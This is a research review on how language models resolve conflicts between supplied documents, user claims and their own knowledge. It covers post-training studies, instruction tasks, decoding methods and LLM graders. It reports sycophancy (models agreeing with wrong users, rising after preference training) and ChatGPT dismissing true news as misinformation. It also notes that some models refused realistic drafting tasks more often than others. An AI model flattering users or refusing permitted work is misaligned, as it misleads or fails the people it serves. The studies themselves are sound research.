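In January 2026, hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine WIRED asked several free chatbots why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. ChatGPT replied that the US hadn't invaded and that Maduro was still free, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which quotes the test. Gary Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* quotes an excerpt in which ChatGPT blamed the confusion on causes such as sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Marcus adds that the chatbots from Anthropic and Google didn't make this mistake.

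WIRED called the denial expected behaviour for a model whose training data ended in September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review objected that an old cutoff would have made the answers consistently outdated, but researchers at the Tow Center didn't find that when they asked ChatGPT the same question.

WIRED's question assumed the news was true, but WIRED didn't supply an article, so the case doesn't show how ChatGPT would have treated one. In the experiments with passages, most models accepted most true updates. But a model that dismisses unfamiliar news as misinformation could dismiss a genuine article in the same way. ChatGPT should have recognized that the news could be true, because whether a president is in office or in custody can change in a day, and its knowledge was more than a year old.

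## Whether post-training makes models defer to documents

A model may correctly answer 1889 when asked what year the Eiffel Tower opened, but agree with a user who writes, "I think the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899." Researchers call this tendency to agree with users, even when they are wrong, *sycophancy*. A common explanation is that people like replies that agree with them, so a model trained on their preferences learns to agree. If deference to documents has the same origin, it should appear during the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and different training might remove it.

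Post-training usually has several stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, or instruction tuning, the model learns to reproduce example replies. It then goes through *preference training* on pairs of better and worse replies, often by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), the method behind SCOPE's loss. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Models can defer to documents without any post-training. In Li, Chen and Tong's experiments on attention heads, Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B almost never gave the right answer after a coherent false passage, though neither had been post-trained. This isn't surprising in a text predictor, because later sentences in ordinary text usually agree with earlier ones. Post-training can therefore only strengthen or weaken an existing tendency.

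### The same claim from a user and from a document

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, compared the influence of users and documents by attributing the same claim to each. They tested 27 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, eight versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, and 17 versions of Qwen3. None is among the leading models of late 2026. The multiple-choice questions included 1,221 about everyday common sense and 1,319 school maths problems.

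One question is where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the right option is a bank. The false claim is worded "The answer is department store, I assume" when it comes from a user and "The answer is department store, documents say" when it comes from a document. Each question had 13 prompts: one without a claim, four with a single claim, and eight with claims from both sources in either order. Li and colleagues also repeated the test with fuller sentences that included details from the question. The false claims named the wrong option that the model found most plausible, which made them hard to resist.

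To measure each source's influence, they used logistic regression, which estimates how different conditions change the odds of a right answer:

log(odds) = b₀ + b₁ · (model right without claims) + b₂ · (user makes a claim) + b₃ · (user's claim is true) + b₄ · (document makes a claim) + b₅ · (document's claim is true)

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A true claim from the user adds b₂ + b₃ to the log odds compared with no claim from the user, which multiplies the odds by e^(b₂ + b₃). The *user-to-document ratio* is this multiplier divided by the multiplier for a true claim from a document, e^(b₄ + b₅). A ratio below 1 means true claims raise the odds more when they come from a document.

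On the common-sense questions, a true claim multiplied GPT-4o's odds of answering correctly by 7.88 if it came from a user and by 10.53 if it came from a document, a user-to-document ratio of 0.75. Even a ratio well below 1 can mean a small difference in practice. If GPT-4o would otherwise have a 50% chance of being right, the user's claim would raise that to 89% and the document's to 91%.

The ratio averaged 0.895, ranged from 0.43 to 1.55, and was below 1 in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. Part of this preference may come from the wording. Users' claims were introduced with "assume" or "suppose" and documents' claims with "state" or "say", and Du and colleagues found that hedges make a claim less persuasive. The fuller sentences almost removed the difference, and the ratio then averaged 0.97 for common sense and 0.99 for maths.

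The order of the claims mattered more than their source. On the common-sense questions, whichever claim came last, just before the question, had more influence. When that was the document's claim, the document's median share of the total influence, which includes the model's own knowledge, was 36% and the user's was 20%. When the user's claim came last, the document's share was 22% and the user's was 29%.

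The ratio covers only true claims, so it doesn't show how often a false document misleads a model. Li and colleagues measured this separately, using prompts with a single claim. Depending on the source and the question set, models that had been right kept their answers after a false claim 31–41% of the time on average, while models that had been wrong accepted a true claim 78–90% of the time. In one comparison, models kept 41% of their right answers when the false claim came from a user and 31% when it came from a document. If deference to documents were just sycophancy, one would expect false claims from users to overturn at least as many right answers as those from documents.

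### What changed after post-training

Comparing models before and after post-training, Li and colleagues found that the average user-to-document ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 for Llama and from 0.95 to 0.84 for Qwen3. Averaging their results separately for each question set gives a less consistent picture:

| Models | Questions | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Common sense | 1.32 | 0.97 |
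| Llama | Maths | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 | Common sense | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 | Maths | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The fall for Qwen3 comes entirely from the common-sense questions.

Li and colleagues conclude that post-training strengthens the preference for documents over users. On maths problems, however, documents lost influence relative to what the model already knew in all four Llama models. Before post-training, a true claim about a maths problem multiplied Llama-3-70B's odds of being right by 43 if it came from a user and by 53 if it came from a document. Afterwards, the multipliers were 4 and 6. Both sources lost most of their influence, but the preference for documents grew because users lost a slightly larger share.

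The survival rate for right answers rose from 16% to 42% in maths but only from 34% to 35% in common sense. The correction rate fell from 83% to 77% in maths and rose from 88% to 90% in common sense. Better maths skills could explain much of the rise in the maths survival rate. The post-trained group includes Qwen3 models that reason before answering, which solved 84–99% of the maths problems without help. They could therefore work out an answer again instead of accepting the claim. Post-training made almost no difference on the common-sense questions, which are closer to a conflict about facts.

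### Reliance on documents can rise and then fall

Comparing only the start and end of post-training can miss large changes in between. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested three older models (Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) every 50 steps during supervised fine-tuning. The test passages contained false claims. For example, one biography credited the physicist Enrico Fermi with painting the *Mona Lisa*.

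In one training run, Llama-2-7B gave the supplied text's answer about 30% of the time at the start, 60% at the peak and 35% near the end. Someone who tested only the first and last versions would have seen a rise of about five percentage points. Scores on standard tests of maths, knowledge and reading kept improving after the peak, so they did not reveal the fall.

Goyal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by distinguishing two kinds of training example. In one kind, the model needs the document, as with a question about a company's leave policy. In the other, the document repeats something the model already knows, as when a correct brochure gives 1889. Training pushes up the score of the right answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. With invented probabilities, the pushes might be:

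| Training example | p early on | Push early on | p later | Push later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave policy, which requires the handbook | 10% | 0.90 | 98% | 0.02 |
| Opening year, which the model remembers | 70% | 0.30 | 90% | 0.10 |

The handbook example teaches the model to attend to the document. The brochure example can teach it to use its memory instead, if the model's link between the tower and 1889 is already stronger than its tendency to copy a year from the page. The handbook example has the larger effect early in training, so reliance on documents rises at first. It falls once the model has learned to read the handbook, because the brochure example then has the larger effect. Goyal and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen in a simplified one-layer network, over two training steps and at a suitable learning rate.

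They also tested the explanation by removing examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies. Reliance on documents still fell on questions about capitals when they removed examples that named countries or capitals, so newly learned facts weren't the cause. It also fell when they kept only examples that came with a text. But it barely fell when they removed the quarter of examples whose replies the model could best predict without the text.

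Other studies suggest that the training examples determine how much a model uses its documents. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models trained on examples with supporting text relied more on the text they received and less on memory. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that instruction-tuned models became worse at using a supplied text when the prompt contained the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Few examples in the instruction sets the researchers examined depended on a supplied text, so a model may learn to give the user's words less weight.

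These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because a model can come to prefer documents to users while relying less on both, as the Llama models did in maths. Goyal and colleagues compare documents with memory. The net change they found in Llama-2-7B was small, as was the change in survival on the common-sense questions.

### Looking for the effect of preference training

Goyal and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues compared models before and after all stages of post-training. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) examined the stages separately in four Llama and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one of the four, Llama-3.2-1B, themselves and tested copies saved during training.

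Wangsajaya and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B on two sets of questions with false passages. The model gave the passage's answer roughly 80–90% of the time throughout supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so preference training had little effect on how often it deferred. One of the sets came from Goyal and colleagues, so the steep fall in deference they found in older models may not be general. Because Wangsajaya and colleagues saved a copy of the model only every 1,000 steps during supervised fine-tuning, they could have missed an early rise, but they should have seen a later fall like Llama-2-7B's.

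Training did change which passages the models used. After supervised fine-tuning, all four models were more likely to follow passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. Preference training mostly reversed this in Llama-3.2-1B but made Llama-3.1-8B favour similar wording even more. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute the difference to the preference data. In both models' data, the better replies shared more words with the question than the worse ones did, but the gap was about four times as large for Llama-3.1-8B. The models also differ in size, so the data may not be the only cause.

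The evidence that preference training increases sycophancy is clearer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Much of the increase came from pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the better reply and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the worse. No person chose between those replies, so people's liking for agreement can't have caused the effect directly, though Qwen3-32B may have learned the habit from earlier preference training and passed it on. Supervised fine-tuning may contribute too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-7B was trained on about 17 times as many supervised fine-tuning examples as preference pairs.

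Sycophancy and deference to a document can overlap, because a brochure that a user pastes into a chat is part of the user's message. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, placed the same false paragraph in either the user's turn or the assistant's. Before instruction tuning, all four open-weight models were misled most when the paragraph was in the assistant's turn. After tuning, three of the four were misled most when it was in a separate user turn.

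These rankings show which turn had the most influence, but not whether instruction tuning made the models easier to mislead overall. In most models, the advantage of the user's turn shrank as Han and colleagues lengthened the false text from one paragraph to three. Being in the user's message may therefore increase the influence of a single pasted sentence more than that of a whole brochure.

None of these studies measures both sycophancy and deference to documents in the same model after each training stage, so none can show that sycophancy causes the deference. Li and colleagues come closest to comparing the two, but their "documents" are single sentences with a label rather than full texts.

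### Training models to accept only true claims

Training can change how much a model defers to documents, wherever that deference came from. Context-DPO makes models follow documents more, and the fine-tuning that Schuster and colleagues tested makes models less persuaded by repeated claims. But a model that rejects false claims should still accept true ones, so Li and colleagues tried to teach models to tell them apart.

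They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on common-sense and maths questions in two ways. *Standard* training used only questions without claims. In *mixed* training, 70% of the examples contained true, false or conflicting claims from users and documents, and the target was always the right answer. The results below are averages over both question sets. The accuracy columns include prompts where the user and the document made the same claim:

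| Model | Training | Accuracy with true claims (%) | Accuracy with false claims (%) | Survival rate (%) | Correction rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 93.6 | 16.1 | 25 | 86 |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 90.4 | 27.3 | 38 | 79 |
| Llama-3-8B | Mixed | 85.8 | 44.3 | 59 | 65 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 96.7 | 10.7 | 18 | 92 |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard | 96.7 | 21.4 | 31 | 88 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mixed | 89.6 | 51.7 | 67 | 65 |

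Mixed training made both models reject more claims of every kind, but it also made them better at distinguishing true claims from false ones. The sum of the survival and correction rates, which would be 100% if a model accepted claims at random, rose from 111% to 124% for Llama and from 110% to 132% for Qwen3.

At the accuracies in the table, mixed training helps Qwen3 when fewer than about 85% of claims are true, and Llama when fewer than about 78% are. A company with a reliable staff handbook would do better with the original models. The training data may have taught the models to expect many false claims, since only 60% of the training prompts with claims contained true ones, excluding prompts where the sources disagreed.

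The fine-tuned models' scores on general tests of knowledge and maths changed by at most about two points, so the training did little damage elsewhere. But the test for discrimination used the same question types and sentence templates as the training, so it doesn't show that the models would recognize a false claim in a real brochure. Answers to common-sense and maths questions also seldom change over time, so a model trained on them gets little practice at giving up an answer that used to be right, which it would have to do to accept the new ticket price.

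## Whether instructions settle which source wins

Users can avoid much of the dispute between the first two views by naming the source they want. If the editor asks, "According to this brochure, when did the tower open?", the answer is 1899 under both views, because the question is about the brochure. If the pupil asks, "When did the tower really open? This brochure may be wrong," even someone who holds the first view can accept 1889, because the pupil has asked the model to overrule the document.

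Instructions can settle the conflict only if models can follow both kinds. For the editor, the model has to repeat a date it would otherwise reject, and for the pupil, it has to keep its own answer even though the prompt contains a false one.

### The same conflict in five tasks

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by changing them while keeping the conflict the same. They began with about 13,700 questions that have at least two acceptable answers. They kept a question only if the model, asked about each answer in several wordings, always accepted one and rejected the other. This left 7,250 questions for GPT-5.2 and 177 for OLMo2-7B.

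Each question came with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, one that plausibly contradicted it, and one that implausibly contradicted it. For example, a model might answer that debris from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contradiction would be that Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one would be that a dance party did.

The researchers then set five tasks. With the brochure, the expected answers would be:

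| Task | Instruction | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Extract the sentence that answers the question | The brochure's sentence with 1899 |
| Passage only | Answer only from the passage | 1899 |
| Memory only | Ignore the passage | 1889 |
| Passage and memory | Combine the passage with your own knowledge | Both years |
| Two passages | Reflect both passages, even if they disagree | Both years |

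In every task except copying, the model chose from four options and could select more than one. The percentages of expected answers in the memory-only task were:

| Model | Agreeing passage | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2 | 33.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
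| OLMo2-13B | 57.5 | 31.6 | 50.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.2 |

An agreeing passage may have helped the models, so the drop from 89.2% to 33.7% may exaggerate the harm from a plausible contradiction. But that can't explain the 38-point gap between the two kinds of contradiction. GPT-5.2 could often ignore a passage when told to, but much less reliably when the passage was plausible. Not all of these failures are factual errors, because the questions have more than one acceptable answer.

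In the passage-only task, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with an agreeing one. The paper calls this the largest such drop, but its detailed results show a larger one for Qwen2.5-14B, from 87.4% to 41.6%. The passage's plausibility therefore affected GPT-5.2's answers even when the instructions specified which source to use. For example, the model might refuse to repeat the brochure's date for the editor if it dated the tower to 1650, but might repeat a brochure date of 1899 to a pupil who had asked it to ignore the brochure.

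Stronger wording helped only a little. Sun and colleagues compared a neutral instruction with one that began "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". In the memory-only task with a plausible contradiction, the stronger wording raised Mistral-7B's score from 15% to 23%, but OLMo2-7B's average across tasks fell from 45% to 31%. In the same experiment, Mistral did better in the passage-only task when the passage contradicted the model's knowledge than when the two agreed, the reverse of the main results. The paper doesn't explain this, so the passage-only scores for small models deserve some caution.

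Conflict hardly affected copying. Qwen2.5-14B scored between 78 and 83 with every kind of passage. A user who needs the tower's opening date from the brochure may therefore do better to ask for the sentence that contains it than to ask, "According to the brochure, when did the tower open?"

### Asking for both answers

Models did poorly on the tasks that called for two answers. In the passage-and-memory task, open-weight models selected exactly the two expected options at most 2.1% of the time when a plausible passage contradicted what they knew, and 6–14% of the time when the passage was implausible.

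The paper's main measure for these tasks, the *F1 score*, makes the results look better because it gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of selected options that are right, with recall, the share of right options that the model selected:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that selects only 1889 when both years are expected has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 score is 66.7 out of 100. A model that always gave only one of the two right answers would therefore score 66.7 on the two-passage task. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was implausible.

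The instructions may explain some of these failures. In the passage-and-memory task, the prompt told the model to use its "best possible knowledge" and warned that the source might be unreliable, but it never directly asked for both answers. Giving only one could reasonably count as following the prompt. The two-passage prompt was clearer, since it asked for a response covering both passages even if they contradicted each other.

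Sun and colleagues also added explanations to the plausible passages. Qwen2.5-14B's score rose from 70.2% to 85.5% in the passage-only task but fell from 25.7% to 4.1% in the memory-only task. To check whether length alone had this effect, they repeated the original passage until it was about as long as the version with the explanation. Repetition helped about as much as an explanation, or more, when the model had to follow the passage, and it lowered scores less when the model had to ignore it. In the tasks that called for both answers, repetition reduced errors overall, but the remaining errors favoured the repeated answer.

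### An instruction to check the document

A user who doubts the brochure might write, "Check whether this is reliable, then answer from it." Lai and Huang found that a prompt of this kind can make errors more common. They compared their ordinary prompt, which let models use both sources, with a *Verify* prompt, an instruction to check the passage and then either answer from it or decline.

For events before the models' cutoffs, GPT-5.1 went from repeating the answers in 42.7% of false passages to repeating 74.8% under Verify. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 33.9% to 87.0%. Accuracy with true passages fell, from 92.3% to 62.5% for GPT-5.1, almost entirely because the model declined to answer.

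The main problem was telling models to give the passage priority, not asking them to check it. On 902 questions about events after the models' cutoffs, the priority instruction alone made them repeat more false answers, and adding the check reduced the number in all five models tested. But a coherent false passage can still pass a check for relevance and consistency, and the rest of the Verify prompt then stops the model from using what it knows.

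A prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge worked better. It restored 82.5–98.9% of the right answers about earlier events that Verify had displaced, and accuracy on true passages changed by less than a percentage point. But those percentages exclude questions on which the model had already repeated the false answer under the comparison prompt, as DeepSeek-V3 did about 80% of the time, so they don't show that a warning makes a model reliably resist false documents.

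### Changing the probabilities to match the request

In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) tested two instructions on the same questions and documents. *Strict mode* tells the model to answer from the document, while *truth mode* warns that the document may mislead and asks for the factually correct answer. They also proposed *Intent-Guided Decoding*, which changes the model's token probabilities to fit the mode.

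The method compares the model's predictions under the user's full prompt with predictions from two other sources. A *document run* answers from the most relevant snippet of the document, and a *memory run* averages three prompts without the document. It then works in two stages:

1. It gives the remembered answer at once if the three memory prompts largely agree, the memory run finds that answer at least three times as likely as the document's, and the full prompt doesn't favour the document's answer. The likelihoods are adjusted for length.
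2. Otherwise, it writes the answer token by token and adjusts the probabilities wherever the document and memory runs disagree.

The adjustment in the second stage is

new probability ∝ probability under the full prompt × (probability in the document run / probability in the memory run)^λ

A positive λ favours the document and a negative one favours memory. To set λ, the method starts with a prior probability of trusting the document, which is 0.9 in strict mode and 0.3 in truth mode. It multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the document run's confidence to the memory run's, and converts the result into a probability π. Then

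λ = s(2π − 1)

where s is larger when the runs disagree more and when the favoured source seems more reliable. In strict mode, memory wins only if its run is more than nine times as confident as the document's. In truth mode, the document wins only if its run is more than about 2.3 times as confident as memory's.

With invented probabilities for the brochure, equal confidence in the two runs and s = 1, the results would be:

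| | 1899 | 1889 |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 62% | 38% |
| Document run | 95% | 5% |
| Memory run | 5% | 95% |
| Strict mode, λ = 0.8 | 99% | 1% |
| Truth mode, λ = −0.4 | 13% | 87% |

For simplicity, the table uses the same full-prompt probabilities in both modes, although the different instructions would change them.

Jin and colleagues tested five open-weight models on three sets of questions with false documents. The right answer was the document's in strict mode and the real-world one in truth mode. Averaged over the three sets, the percentages of right answers were:

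| Model | No document, true answer | Truth mode, instruction alone | Truth mode, with the method | Strict mode, instruction alone | Strict mode, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 70 | 17 | 66 | 82 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 30 | 74 | 82 | 90 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67 | 36 | 59 | 78 | 82 |
| Phi-4 | 61 | 33 | 57 | 81 | 84 |
| Mistral-7B | 60 | 13 | 43 | 79 | 81 |

The instruction alone worked fairly well for the editor but badly for the pupil. Qwen3-32B gave the true answer 70% of the time without a document, but only 17% of the time when given a false document and a warning that it might mislead. The method recovered most of this loss, which supports the evidence from attention heads that models can still have the right answer available while repeating a false document.

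The method lowered truth-mode accuracy by about 2 to 5 points on three other sets, where the documents were correct. If the two groups of questions are comparable, it improves overall accuracy when fewer than roughly 85–95% of documents are correct, depending on the model.

Truth mode has a more serious weakness with facts that change. If the brochure's ticket price and the old price in the model's memory had the same probabilities as the two years in the example, the method would give the old price an 87% chance. The prior of 0.3 favors memory over the document whenever the user asks for the truth.

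The method also requires information about which mode the user wants. Each test question came with the mode specified, so the results don't show whether a system could infer it from an ordinary request.

### Grading against a false answer key

Researchers often use a language model to grade another model's answers against a key. The instruction makes the key the only standard, so it should easily settle which source wins. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 models as graders by replacing the right answers in the key with false ones.

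One question asked who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, and the original answer key was Gianluigi Buffon. One false key was an unrelated name, Joyce John II, and another was a plausible goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. Each grader judged one answer that matched the original key and one that matched the false key. When given a false key, the grader should have rejected Buffon and accepted the answer that matched the false key.

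With the original keys, the five graders below were right 92–99% of the time on science questions. With false keys, their accuracy was:

| Grader | Unrelated false key (%) | Plausible false key (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 85.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 49.8 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 49.3 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.2 | 78.8 |

GPT-4o rejected most answers, so its 49.8% doesn't mean that it was guessing. A grader that rejected every answer would score 50%. When the key was false and unrelated, GPT-4o accepted only 14.0% of the answers that matched the key and correctly rejected 85.5% of those that didn't.

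Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to the graders' own beliefs. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement key was the grader's own answer, so the graders could follow the procedure when they agreed with the key. The drop was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which models probably believe less strongly.

Telling GPT-4o to use only the answer key and disregard its own knowledge reduced its drop on science questions with unrelated keys from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points. In one such case, the key named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The grader replaced him with Shere Khan in its reasoning, then marked an answer of Bing Russell wrong. An unrelated key looks like a mistake, and a human grader might want to report it, but the model graders could do so only by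 giving the wrong grade.

The paper concludes that greater capacity doesn't remove the problem. That holds for some comparisons of model size, but GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on each of the four question sets, so the problem may be small in newer graders. Sun and colleagues suspect the opposite, partly because GPT-5.2 did badly in the memory-only task with plausible passages. But in that task GPT-5.2 followed a passage it should have ignored, which is a different error from a biased grader's failure to follow the key. GPT-5.2's 31-point loss in the passage-only task is better evidence for their concern, though comparing an answer with a key may be easier than answering from an implausible passage.

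These errors can also distort research on knowledge conflict. If a study counts 1899 as the right answer because it is in the brochure, a grader like GPT-4o may mark a faithful reply as wrong. The tested model would then seem to follow documents less often than it does.

### Questions that name no source

Many requests don't say which source to use. A user may paste in the brochure and ask only, "When did it open?" The pasted text suggests that the answer should come from the brochure, but the question is about the tower.

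When a request doesn't say which source to prefer, models usually treat it as a question about the document. All five models that Jeripity Venkata tested did this when given bare false sentences with no instruction about sources. Luo and colleagues gave newer models a question and a false document, apparently also without such an instruction. The models usually chose the document's answer on every question set except FaithEval's, whose false claims are easier to recognize.

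Only about a third of the replies mentioned the conflict. For Gemini and the two open-weight models, it came up more often in the reasoning than in the explanation to the user, while for Claude it came up more often in the explanation. GPT-5.4's output mentioned conflicts most often overall.

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues put the false documents into realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 complied more often, and when it did, it corrected the false claim more often than the others. So without an instruction about sources, the same request can lead to a refusal, a corrected leaflet or a leaflet that repeats the error, depending on the model.

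It isn't clear which of these replies users would want. Luo and colleagues judge them by how well they limit harm to someone who has unknowingly supplied a false document. Sun and colleagues choose the expected answer for each task, and Jin and colleagues for each mode. These standards are the researchers' own and don't measure what users expect. A more direct test would give people a document with an error, let them ask questions in their own words, and then ask which reply they had wanted.

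Until there is such evidence, developers have to choose a default. In the brochure case, giving both opening years for the tower is reasonable, and OpenAI's published rules also allow the model to ask what the user meant. Better instructions can't fully replace a good default, because a user who trusts the document, like the pupil with the brochure, has no reason to ask the model to look beyond it.
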